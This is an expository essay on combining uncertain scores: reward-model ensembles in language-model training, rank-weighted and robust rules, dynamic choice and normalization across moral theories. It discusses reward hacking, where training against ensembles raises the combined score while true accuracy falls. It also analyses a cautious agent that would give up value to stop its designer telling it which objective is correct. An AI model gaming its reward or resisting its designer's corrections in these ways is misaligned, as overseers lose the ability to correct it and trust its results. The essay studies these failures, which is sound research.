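Developers of language models face the same problem when they train several reward models on human comparisons. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, but the models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely.

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty. The first two are OWA rules, but the variance penalty is not, because raising a score can lower the result. With a penalty of half the variance, raising A's best score from 12 to 15 lowers A's value from −6 to −11.

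In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined the scores of five reward models using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They tested these ensembles on summarization and helpful-assistant tasks. Ensembles worked better than single models, especially when the five models differed from the first stage of training onward, but the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. Coste and colleagues had reported better results for the minimum. One difference is that Coste and colleagues used preference labels from a larger model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people.

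Any rule that sorts the scores must first make them comparable across models. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another, so adding 5 to all its scores for a question would not change its predictions, but it could change which model gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also centers each model's estimates before taking the minimum.

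Developers can be cautious without changing how they combine the scores. Banerjee and colleagues penalise a language model more heavily during training for moving towards answers on which the reward models disagree. In a simulation with three possible answers, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a single reward model to lower its scores for the answers that a search against it would select, while still predicting the human comparisons. Selecting summaries with this model raised the win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

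### One formula for three rules

Hahami and colleagues (2026) derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from the entropic average. As in Hansen and Sargent's approach, an adversary shifts probability towards the lowest scores and incurs a penalty, here β times the relative entropy. An answer's value is the lowest sum of expected score and penalty that the adversary can reach, which is the entropic average with θ = 1/β.

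A very large β makes the adversary weak and gives the mean, while a β close to 0 gives the minimum. The formula expands into a series that begins with the mean minus a variance penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. For normally distributed scores, the formula equals these two terms exactly.

The table applies this to the earlier ensemble in which eight reward models score an answer 10 and two score it 0.

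| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Entropic value | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 5.88 | 6.4 |
| 1 | Almost 1 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Almost 1 | 0.80 | −8 |

The two columns of values agree only when the adversary is weak, because these scores are far from normally distributed.

The adversary's weights depend on the gaps between scores, not just on their ranks. If the two low models scored the answer 9 instead of 0, their combined weight at β = 5 would fall from 0.65 to 0.23. BROIL with λ at 0.5 and a worst fraction of one fifth would give them 0.6 in both cases. Small disagreements therefore have little effect on an entropic rule's weights, while a rank rule gives the lowest scores the same weight whatever the size of the gap.

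Hahami and colleagues also show that a different starting point leads to an optimistic version of the formula, which raises an answer's value when the reward models disagree. Caution therefore follows from the decision to plan for an adversary, not from the mathematics alone. They suggest CVaR for scores with a high risk of extreme values, but they ran no experiments with it.

### What the agent is uncertain about

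Other recent methods resemble BROIL but protect against different kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) addresses uncertainty about the true reward function. The agent has a reference policy and a proxy reward that imperfectly measures what the designer wants. The true reward could be any function that has correlation r with the proxy over the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. The agent applies maximin to this infinite set without assigning credences to the functions in it.

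Liu and colleagues rescale the proxy so that under the reference policy it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If m is a new policy's average proxy reward, the lowest average true reward is

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. With r at 0.6, a policy with m = 2 and χ² = 8 has a worst case of 1.2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, which is worse than the reference policy's 0. A policy with m = 1 and χ² = 1.25 has a worst case of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the agent chooses it despite its lower proxy reward.

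The method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that relies on a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. The tests included traffic control, a simulated pandemic, blood glucose control and language model training. In the language model test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. The new method directly maximizes the worst-case return used in these comparisons. But in the traffic and pandemic tasks, its policies also generally had higher and steadier average returns across 1,000 possible reward functions that Liu and colleagues drew at each of several correlations. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and there is no established way to choose r. Liu and colleagues used a search to select values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

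*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies graded rank weights to the costs of a language model's answers rather than to candidate reward functions. A single learned cost model scores how harmful each answer is, and the method gives more weight to the worst part of the distribution of these costs across many questions and answers. This addresses uncertainty about how harmful the language model's next answer will be, but assumes that the cost model is correct.

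Chittepu and colleagues compared several weightings with Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost. One weighting increases linearly with cost, which corresponds to r(p) = p². The cost model classified 93% of the answers from Safe RLHF as safe, compared with 94% for linear weights, 96% for exponential weights and 97% for CVaR. CVaR and linear weights made answers less helpful than Safe RLHF did, but exponential weights did not. On a separate set of harmful requests, another language model rated the exponential version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28% of cases and more harmful in 20%. Intermediate rank weights can therefore be useful in training language models, but this experiment did not test how to combine rival reward models.

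### Graded weights on reward ensembles

No published experiment seems to apply gradually falling rank weights to an ensemble of language reward models. The OWA rules that researchers have tested on such ensembles are the mean, the median and the minimum.

The missing test is worth running because graded weights can produce rankings that no blend of the mean and the minimum can. Suppose five reward models score two answers. The first has a true quality of 2, but one model overrates it, so its scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. The second has a true quality of 4, but one model underrates it, so its scores are 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4.

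| Rule | Weights, worst first | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 each | 4 | 3.4 |
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| BROIL, λ = 0.5, worst fifth | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Standard Gini weights | 0.36, 0.28, 0.2, 0.12, 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |

The mean chooses the worse answer because of the overrated score, and the minimum chooses it because of the underrated score, so every mixture of the two chooses it as well. With five models, the worst fifth is a single model, so BROIL is one of these mixtures. The Gini weights and the median both choose the better answer. But the median gives no weight to the two lowest scores, so it fails when three of the five models overrate an answer. How often real ensembles produce such patterns has to be measured.

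### Errors that every hypothesis shares

No choice of weights can reveal an error that all the hypotheses share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves this for reward models and for language models used as judges. Suppose three models score an answer 7, 8 and 9. The true quality could be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it could be 2, with errors of 5, 6 and 7. The scores are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the scores must give the same result. In general, one can add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract it from every model's error without changing any score.

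If every reward model overestimates an answer by 6, an OWA rule raises the answer's value by 6, because its weights add up to 1. The shared error doesn't change the variance across models, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't correct it either. Banerjee and colleagues' guarantee rules out this case by assuming that the models' estimates are centered on the true reward.

Partly shared errors limit how much an ensemble can help. If J models have errors of equal variance and the correlation between any two is ρ, averaging them reduces error variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98.

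Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. All the models in one ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Training against ensembles produced summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when the goal was general quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several models judged a language model's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined score kept rising.

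BROIL has the same limit. In the trash-collecting task, every hypothesis was a weighted sum of three features: being in the gray area, being in the white area and picking up trash. If the robot could also break something valuable, none of the hypotheses would include a penalty for the damage, so even the worst of them would not discourage it.

A designer can respond by adding hypotheses. Liu and colleagues' set includes reward functions that no one has trained a model to represent, so it can cover errors that a whole ensemble shares. But the designer still has to choose the correlation r, and cannot tell from the proxy's scores alone how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

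Detecting a shared error requires an independent measure of quality. A stronger judge can provide one, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that random errors in that judge look exactly like an error shared by all the other models. Two outside measures with unrelated errors solve this problem. The designer calculates each model's apparent errors against each measure, then finds the covariance between the two sets, which leaves out the measures' own noise. This works best when the two measures have little in common, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a language model that had no part in the training.

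## What happens when the agent learns and acts over time

So far, the agent has made one choice with fixed credences. In practice, an agent acts many times and gets evidence between actions, for example when its designer tells it that one of the value hypotheses is wrong. An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness and updates its credences in the standard way never has a reason to depart from the plan it judged best at the start. An agent that uses rank weights sometimes has a reason to, even when it learns only something it had already allowed for.

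### A preference that reverses

Suppose option f scores 18, 0 and 20 under H1, H2 and H3, and option g scores 5, 5 and 20. The agent has equal credence in all three and uses risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p².

| What the agent knows | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 + 18 × 4/9 + 2 × 1/9 = 8.22 | 5 + 15 × 1/9 = 6.67 |
| H3 is false | 0 + 18 × 1/4 = 4.5 | 5 |
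| H3 is true | 20 | 20 |

The agent initially prefers f. If it learns that H3 is false, its credences in H1 and H2 rise to one half each and it prefers g. If it learns that H3 is true, it is indifferent. So the agent initially prefers f even though it knows that it won't prefer f once it learns whether H3 is true. Averaging favors f by 12.67 to 10 at the start and by 9 to 5 if H3 is false.

The reversal happens because removing H3 changes the ranks. At the start, f does best under H3, so its 18 under H1 is the middle score, and the weights on H2 and H1 are 5/9 and 3/9. Without H3, the 18 becomes the best score, and the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The 0 under H2 now has three times the weight of the 18, up from 1.67 times, although the evidence has not made H2 more likely relative to H1. Ordered weighted averaging (OWA) with weights from the r² curve gives the same values if the agent deletes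 the column for H3.

Like the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns, this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. Both options score 20 under H3, so by that principle the shared score should not affect the choice. But if both scored 0 under H3, f would be worth 2 and g 2.22, and the agent would choose g from the start.

### Commit, anticipate or re-evaluate

Suppose the agent can find out whether H3 is true before it chooses, without giving anything up. Buchak discusses resolute, sophisticated and naive choice, which are three ways of choosing over time.

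A resolute agent sticks to its plan to choose f whatever it learns. Free information does not harm it. But if H3 turns out to be false, the agent must still choose f, even though a fresh evaluation would favor g.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choice. If it asks about H3, it will end up with g or something equally good, which it now values at 6.67. If it doesn't ask, it can take f, which it now values at 8.22. It therefore declines the free information, and would give up as much as 1.5 points under every hypothesis to avoid it. If the information comes from the designer, the agent would give up those points to stop the designer from telling it whether H3 is the right objective. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) notes that economists usually interpret this kind of planning as a game between a person's successive selves, and shows that a person's preferences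 between decision trees can characterize it instead.

A naive agent re-evaluates at each step without predicting what it will do later. It plans to take f, asks about H3, and then switches to g if H3 is false. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a series of trades that exploits such an agent. In our example, the agent might begin with g plus a bonus of 0.5 under every hypothesis, worth 7.17. It trades this for f minus 0.5, worth 7.72, and then learns whether H3 is true. If H3 is false, f minus 0.5 is worth 4 and plain g is worth 5. If H3 is true, they are worth 19.5 and 20. Either way, the agent trades again for plain g, which is worth 0.5 less under every hypothesis than the option it started with.

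Sophisticated agents also lose. Suppose the agent holds f minus 0.5 and can pay another 0.5 to avoid hearing about H3. It pays because hearing the answer would lead it to choose g. It ends up with f minus 1, although it could have kept f minus 0.5 by refusing every offer.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates the independence axiom will sometimes turn down free information, so these losses are not limited to one example. Here f and g each mix a gamble over H1 and H2 with the same third prospect, the 20 under H3. An agent who finds out whether H3 is true ends up with g, the mixture it likes less. Wakker's argument assumes that the agent can foresee the later choice, but not that it approves of that choice. It also assumes that the information changes nothing else, such as the agent's desires. Wakker acknowledges that the argument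 may look circular, since one could always explain an aversion to information by saying that something else had changed.

Schlee proves in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* that complete information never has negative value if the agent respects a weak form of dominance, which limits the objection. An agent that learned which hypothesis is true would choose f under H1 and g under H2. That plan scores 18, 5 and 20 and is worth 11, well above 8.22. Partial information can also help, since learning only whether H2 is true would allow the same plan. But an agent usually learns about its objective from scattered human feedback, and some of that feedback will resemble the answer about H3.

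Capacities that represent ambiguity have the same problem. Elga and Gustafsson prove this for anyone who prefers to bet on Ellsberg's known urn whichever color they bet on, using a case where this person will learn whether the balls drawn from the two urns match.

1. If they match, a bet on red from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on red from the unknown urn wins, so the two bets are equally good. The same is true of the bets on black.
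2. If they differ, red from the known urn wins exactly when black from the unknown urn wins, and black from the known urn wins exactly when red from the unknown urn wins.
3. If the person then prefers red from the known urn, they must also prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known one, which reverses their original preference about black.
4. Otherwise, red from the unknown urn is at least as good as red from the known one, and the preference about red no longer holds.

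The proof requires only that preferences are complete and transitive, and that possibilities the agent has ruled out no longer matter, though resolute agents reject that last condition.

### Judging the plan as a whole

Defenders of resolute choice argue that a plan should be judged as a whole, including the risks that did not materialize. The usual source for this argument is Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). The earlier coin toss between two policies makes the idea plausible. Once the coin has landed, following the result has a Gini welfare of 2.5, while tossing again has a welfare of 5, so a planner who ignored the past would keep tossing forever. Someone who judges the whole plan follows the result, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

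A resolute agent can treat f the same way. It keeps the weights that H1 and H2 had at the start, which are in the ratio 3 to 5. After learning that H3 is false, it therefore values f at 18 × 3/8 = 6.75 and g at 5. But the agent then has to explain why a hypothesis it knows to be false should still affect how cautious it is about the other two.

Rachael Briggs presses the objection against sophisticated agents by adding a reward for accepting the information. Suppose the agent gets 1 extra point under every hypothesis if it asks about H3. It still refuses, because it expects to choose g after asking, and g plus 1 is worth 7.67, which is less than f. Yet asking and then choosing f would give it 1 point more than f under every hypothesis.

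Buchak replies that a sophisticated agent has no such option, because it cannot choose, at any single time, both to ask and to take f later. On this view an agent is a series of selves, each of which can influence the next but cannot choose for it. Two people who respond sensibly to each other can likewise reach a result that is worse for both, and most theorists do not call either of them irrational. If the agent is instead a single chooser extended over time, it can choose the whole plan, and resolute choice avoids the loss. Buchak does not decide between these views, but agrees that naive choice is irrational. Buchak also accepts that anyone who endorses sophisticated choice and thinks such losses are irrational must reject REU.

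Whether an artificial agent is resolute or naive is partly a design decision. A policy specifies in advance what to do after every observation, so an agent that chooses a policy once and follows it is resolute. An agent that recomputes its policy whenever its credences change is naive, unless it also predicts the recomputations. Committing to a policy avoids the money pumps, but the designer must accept that the agent may act on a plan it would reject after updating its evaluation.

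### Why dynamic programming needs separable parts

Dynamic programming is a standard way to find a good policy. It works backwards from the end of a task, finding the best action in each situation and recording its value. To choose an action in an earlier situation, the agent then needs only the immediate reward and the recorded values of the situations that might follow. Discarding inferior continuations early saves a great deal of work, but it is safe only if improving part of a plan always improves the whole.

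It isn't safe with f and g. Working backwards, the agent would reach the situation in which H3 is false, record g's value of 5 and discard f, so it would never find the plan worth 8.22.

Galand and Perny (2012), in *Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty*, found the same problem in route planning, where the cost of each road depends on which of several scenarios is true. In their example, one route to a junction costs 0, 100 and 0 in the three scenarios, and another costs 100, 0 and 0. Their Choquet costs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.5 and 0.4, so a planner working in stages would discard the first route. But the road from the junction to the destination costs 0, 0 and 100. Adding it raises the Choquet costs to 0.7 and 0.8, so the full journey is better by the first route.

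Finding the best route under a Choquet integral is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Galand and Perny offer two exact algorithms. The first discards a partial route only if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. The second ranks complete routes by a simpler score. If the planner is cautious, an expected cost with suitable probabilities never exceeds the Choquet cost, so the planner can use it to rule out the remaining routes without checking them.

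### Only the extremes and the mean

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which risk measures are compatible with dynamic programming when the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. A policy's expected return varies across the possible environments, and a risk measure combines these returns into one number. Compatibility means that the value of a state equals the risk measure of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This can be required either for every fixed policy without memory or for the best achievable values, and they prove that the two requirements are equivalent.

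The theorem covers risk measures that meet three conditions:

- The result depends only on the probabilities of the different returns, not on which environment produces them. This is called law invariance.
- Raising the return in every environment never lowers the result.
- The result is not the same for everything.

The equations must hold for every finite problem where uncertainty about transitions is independent across states and any mixture of two possible environments is also possible. Without these restrictions, even evaluating by the worst case would not satisfy the equations.

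| Environment | Compatible rules |
|---|---|
| Unknown but fixed for the whole run | Worst case, best case |
| Drawn afresh at every step | Worst case, best case, mean |

If a continuity condition replaces the second condition on the risk measure, no rule is compatible with a fixed environment, and only the mean is compatible with an environment that changes at every step.

The proof first shows that a compatible rule must give the sum of two independent returns a value equal to the sum of their separate values. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fails this condition. Suppose two independent amounts are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At level 1/2, each has a CVaR of 0.25, but their total has a CVaR of 0.67 instead of 0.5. The p² rule also fails, giving 0.33 for each amount and 0.77 for the total.

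Among rules that never fall when returns rise, only the entropic averages and mixtures of them add up in this way. A compatible rule must also double when all the returns double, which leaves the minimum, the mean, the maximum and mixtures of the three. Finally, the rule's value for a product of independent, nonnegative returns must equal the product of its values for each return, which excludes the mixtures. For example, half the mean plus half the minimum gives 0.25 for each of the two amounts above, but 0.125 for their product instead of 0.0625. So by the theorem, no compatible rule lies between the mean and the worst case.

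The mean return can fail to satisfy the dynamic programming equation even in a fixed environment. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, the agent earns 1 at each step until it leaves the starting state. The unknown probability of staying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is 1/2. The average return is 1.39, but the right-hand side of the equation is 1.35. They differ because an agent that has stayed for several steps has evidence that the probability is high, and the equation leaves this evidence out. An averaging agent can fix this by including its current credences in the state. This is not enough for an agent that uses rank weights, because its ranking of f and g reverses even when it updates its credences correctly.

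A theorem about uncertain transitions does not automatically apply to uncertain rewards. Part of the reasoning carries over. The two independent amounts could be the unknown rewards of a two-step task, and under CVaR or the p² rule, the value of the total would again differ from the sum of the two rewards' separate values. But the mean works with a fixed, unknown reward function if the agent receives no evidence about it along the way, because the expected total is the sum of the expected rewards.

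The worst case is a less dependable rule when rewards are uncertain. A plan's worst case equals the sum of its steps' worst cases if the unknown rewards in different states vary independently, but a value hypothesis usually fixes the rewards in all states together. Suppose a plan's first step earns 10 under H1 and 0 under H2, and its second step earns 0 under H1 and 10 under H2. The plan earns 10 in total under either hypothesis, but the worst cases of its two steps add up to 0. A complete list of compatible rules for uncertain rewards would need its own proof.

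### Ways round the limit

A designer can optimize whole policies instead of building them from parts. BROIL does this with a linear program when rewards are uncertain. When transitions are uncertain, how often the agent visits each state depends on the environment as well as the policy, and the problem can be much harder. Benyamine and colleagues report that even maximizing the average return over two possible environments is NP-hard. They note that gradient methods are still possible, but that the best policy may need memory, as some fair policies do.

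Another approach adds past rewards to the state. *Beyond CVaR*, by Moghimi and Ku, uses this approach to maximize a spectral risk measure of the total return from a run. The measure is rewritten so that, for a fixed concave function h, the agent only has to maximize the expected value of h(total return). Dynamic programming can do this if the state includes the rewards so far and the current discount. The algorithm then updates h using the return distribution it has learned, and repeats. If each round is computed exactly, the objective never decreases, but the resulting policy may not be the best possible.

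The resulting agent's caution changes as the run goes on. Suppose three fair coin flips each pay 1 or 0, and the agent cares about the worst half of outcomes, those that total 0 or 1. If the first flip pays 1, the total will be in the worst half only if both remaining flips pay 0, which has probability 1/4. If the first flip pays 0, the probability is 3/4. The agent therefore considers the worst quarter of the remaining outcomes after a 1 and the worst three quarters after a 0. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, point out that this may seem unintuitive, but it keeps the agent's behaviour consistent with its attitude towards the whole run.

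Benyamine and colleagues' methods deal with luck within a run. They suggest that a larger state might also help with uncertainty about the environment, but they leave this open. The agent could keep a running total for each candidate reward function, but that would not be enough for a rule like BROIL's, which ranks expected returns across all runs, not the totals from one run.

Nested risk measures keep dynamic programming by changing the objective. The agent applies a risk measure ρ at every step, so the value of a policy is

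ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …))),

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. For f and g, the agent first evaluates what happens if H3 is false and then combines the result with the 20. This makes f worth 4.5 + 15.5 × 1/9 = 6.22 and g worth 6.67. The agent prefers g both before and after learning about H3, so it has no reversal to plan around.

Applying CVaR again at every step can make the agent far too cautious. If ten fair coin flips each pay 1 or 0 and there is no discounting, the CVaR of the total at level 1/2 is about 3.8. The nested version, which applies CVaR at each flip, gives 0 because the worst half of each flip is 0. An agent using it would give up all ten flips for a guaranteed payment of 1.

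A range of credences can have a similar structure. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) describe a condition called rectangularity, due to Epstein and Schneider, that makes dynamic programming possible for agents who plan for the least favorable credences. Here, rectangularity requires the range to include every combination of an allowed credence in H3 with an allowed division of the rest between H1 and H2. The p² rule corresponds to a range that is not rectangular, whose corners are the permutations of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Adding the missing combinations lowers f to 4.89 and leaves g at 6.67, so the agent again chooses g from the start. But the enlarged range allows a credence in H2 of up to 0.74, compared with 0.56 in the original.

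Nested values also depend on the order in which the agent expects to learn things. With the p² rule, f is worth 6.22 if the agent will first learn whether H3 is true, but 8.22 if it will first learn whether H2 is true. The designer therefore has to specify the order in which evidence arrives, as well as the credences and the risk function, even for an option whose results the evidence cannot change.

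## Common scales and hypotheses with extreme stakes

To sort an option's scores, an agent must know whether a score under one hypothesis is higher than a score under another. The running example used a shared scale, which makes this comparison possible. Moral theories and learned reward functions rarely come with a shared scale, though averaging requires less comparability between hypotheses than rank weights do.

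### Comparing units and comparing levels

Suppose one option scores 10 under H1 and 4 under H2, and another scores 6 and 7. Each option's worse score gets a weight of 3/4, and its better score gets 1/4. The table shows what happens if we add 10 to every score under H2.

| Scores | First option | Second option | Rank-weighted values | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 4 | 6, 7 | 5.5 and 6.25 | 7 and 6.5 |
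| 10 added under H2 | 10, 14 | 6, 17 | 11 and 8.75 | 12 and 11.5 |

The second option is 3 points better under H2 both before and after the change. The change raises both options' averages by 5, so the first option keeps its half-point lead under averaging. The rank-weighted choice switches from the second option to the first because the weight of 3/4, which originally fell on H2 for the first option and H1 for the second, now falls on H1 for both.

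*Moral Uncertainty* calls two theories unit-comparable if we can compare differences in choiceworthiness under one with differences under the other. It calls them level-comparable if we can say whether an option's choiceworthiness under one is higher than an option's under the other. Averaging requires only unit-comparability. Maximin requires only level-comparability because it never measures a difference, while graded rank weights require both kinds of comparability.

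Moving a hypothesis's zero point works like changing its credence. With equal credences and r(p) = p², the worst score gets a weight of 5/9 and the best gets 1/9. If we subtract a large enough constant from every score under H3, H3 gives every option its worst score and always gets a weight of 5/9. Adding a large enough constant instead reduces that weight to 1/9, a fivefold change without any new evidence.

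In most theories of choice under uncertainty, outcome levels are easy to compare because a prize of $10 is the same prize whichever ball the person draws. Timonin points out that this is not true when each criterion has its own kind of outcome. A buyer who ranked a car's results across criteria would have to compare its color with its fuel consumption. Value hypotheses are like the car's criteria in this respect.

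Timonin also shows that the missing comparison can be inferred from someone's preferences if those preferences fit a Choquet integral and the criteria interact. For example, with a weight of 3/4 on the lower score and 1/4 on the higher, one point on the lower score is worth three on the higher, so the rate of exchange changes exactly where the two levels are equal. But an agent can't use this method if it needs the rule to work out its preferences in the first place.

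Even comparable units can be hard to find. *Moral Uncertainty* compares utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory that values the square root of a person's years of life. If we use the obvious method and equate the value of saving one more life under both theories, the exchange rate between their units depends on whose life is saved. Saving a 16-year-old who would gain nine years has a value of 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old who would gain nine years, the values are 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian units.

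### Constants that behavior does not reveal

Reward models trained on human comparisons usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, so the comparisons fix the unit of the scores. The zero point remains arbitrary, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones only up to an additive constant.

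This is why Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median across an ensemble "meaningless" if the models have different constants. The training term they added gives the models a common convention, but it does not measure how good the answers are in absolute terms.

Demonstrations also leave the reward's zero point undetermined. If a robot's runs never end, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step adds 0.1/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, this is 10 points, the size of the shift that reversed the choice above. The best policy stays the same, so we cannot infer the constant from a demonstrator's behavior. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so perfect demonstrations do not determine the unit either.

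Unknown constants can make a cautious rule useless. Suppose a robot samples 2,000 reward functions whose constants are spread over 1,000 points, while its policies differ by at most 10 points under any one function. The worst 5% of the samples are then nearly the same 100 reward functions for every policy, because they have the lowest constants. A robot that maximizes CVaR would average over this arbitrary 5% of its hypotheses and give no extra weight to those under which a particular policy does badly.

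### Choosing a zero point

A designer can remove the constants by measuring each score relative to a reference score under the same hypothesis. The reference can be the score of a baseline option, such as doing nothing or, with BROIL's regret target, copying the demonstrator. It can also be the best score any available option achieves, which turns scores into regrets. The table applies several methods to the running example, with rank weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

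| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4.33 | 5 | 4.11 | B |
| Measured from option A | 0 | −4.22 | −5.33 | A |
| Measured from option B | −2.89 | 0 | −3.11 | B |
| Measured from option C | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | B |
| Measured from the best score under each hypothesis | −3.89 | −5 | −6.11 | A |
| Equal ranges | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 | A or B |
| Equal variances | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.97 | B |

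In the earlier example with two options, A and B, whichever option serves as the baseline wins. Relative to A, B scores −4 and 3, which is worth −2.25. Relative to B, A scores 4 and −3, which is worth −1.25. The loss has three times the weight of the gain, so an option beats the baseline only if it gains more than three times what it loses.

This bias is reasonable if the designer trusts the baseline, but harder to defend if the designer chose it only to remove the constants. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a self-driving car on a motorway, where it could mean braking or holding the current course.

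Regret needs no baseline option, but it depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent gains a fourth option, D, which scores 0, 0 and 16. The best score under H3 rises from 7 to 16, so A's largest regret is now 16. A is then worth −8.89, B −8, C −9.78 and D −9.67, so adding D makes the agent switch from A to B.

Subtracting a reference can also discard useful information. *Poolwise* (2026) tested reward models on selecting good answers from a pool covering many prompts. Centering each model's scores on reference answers kept the ranking within each prompt but lowered the quality of the selected set. On an instruction-following test, strict compliance fell for all six models, by 0.059 to 0.107. The uncentered levels evidently carried some information about quality, even though the training comparisons do not determine those levels. This result concerns levels across prompts, and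 levels across hypotheses would need a separate test.

### Equalizing ranges or variances

Normalization replaces both the zero point and the unit. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good under every theory and the worst option as equally bad. In the running example, this turns A's scores into (1, 1, 0) and B's into (0, 1, 1). Their sorted scores are then identical, so no ordered weighted averaging rule can choose between them.

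*Moral Uncertainty* argues that equal ranges give too much influence to theories with only two categories. In its example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits. The lower limit is as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If the two theories have equal ranges over all possible choices, lying to a murderer at the door is as bad under absolutism as that agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

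The book instead recommends equalizing variances, on the grounds that this gives each theory equal influence for a given credence. A theory that scores most options at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so this method shrinks its scores. The result depends on how the designer counts options. In one of the book's examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. Splitting one option into two identical versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. The designer can avoid this by giving each option a size and dividing that size between the versions when an option is split.

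For averaging, the designer only needs to divide each hypothesis's scores by their standard deviation. Also subtracting the mean doesn't affect the choice, because it shifts every option's average by the same amount. Under rank weights, subtracting the mean amounts to a substantial assumption that an average option is equally good under every hypothesis.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance normalization to agents that act over many steps. They divided each theory's estimates of long-run value by a standard deviation based on all the states the agent encounters, then averaged the results, weighted by credence. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where its stakes are higher than usual. They also tried giving each theory a budget of votes to use during a run. With this voting system, raising the stakes for one theory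 did not necessarily increase its influence, and the agent could not choose a compromise that no theory ranked first.

The strongest objection to normalization is that it hides real differences in stakes between theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to strangers and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, far more is at stake if Singer is right, but normalization gives both views equal influence. When two theories disagree about two options, equalizing the theories' ranges or variances always makes an averaging agent follow the theory with more credence.

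### A robot guided by a theory it hardly believes

If a designer keeps the differences in stakes between theories, a theory with very little credence can determine the agent's choices. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50% chance they are home.

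The left room is better under the robot's version of utilitarianism, because the robot can expect to save two people there. Under its version of deontology, it has a near-absolute duty to save the person it knows to be in danger.

| Room | Utilitarianism, credence 0.99 | Deontology, credence 0.01 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

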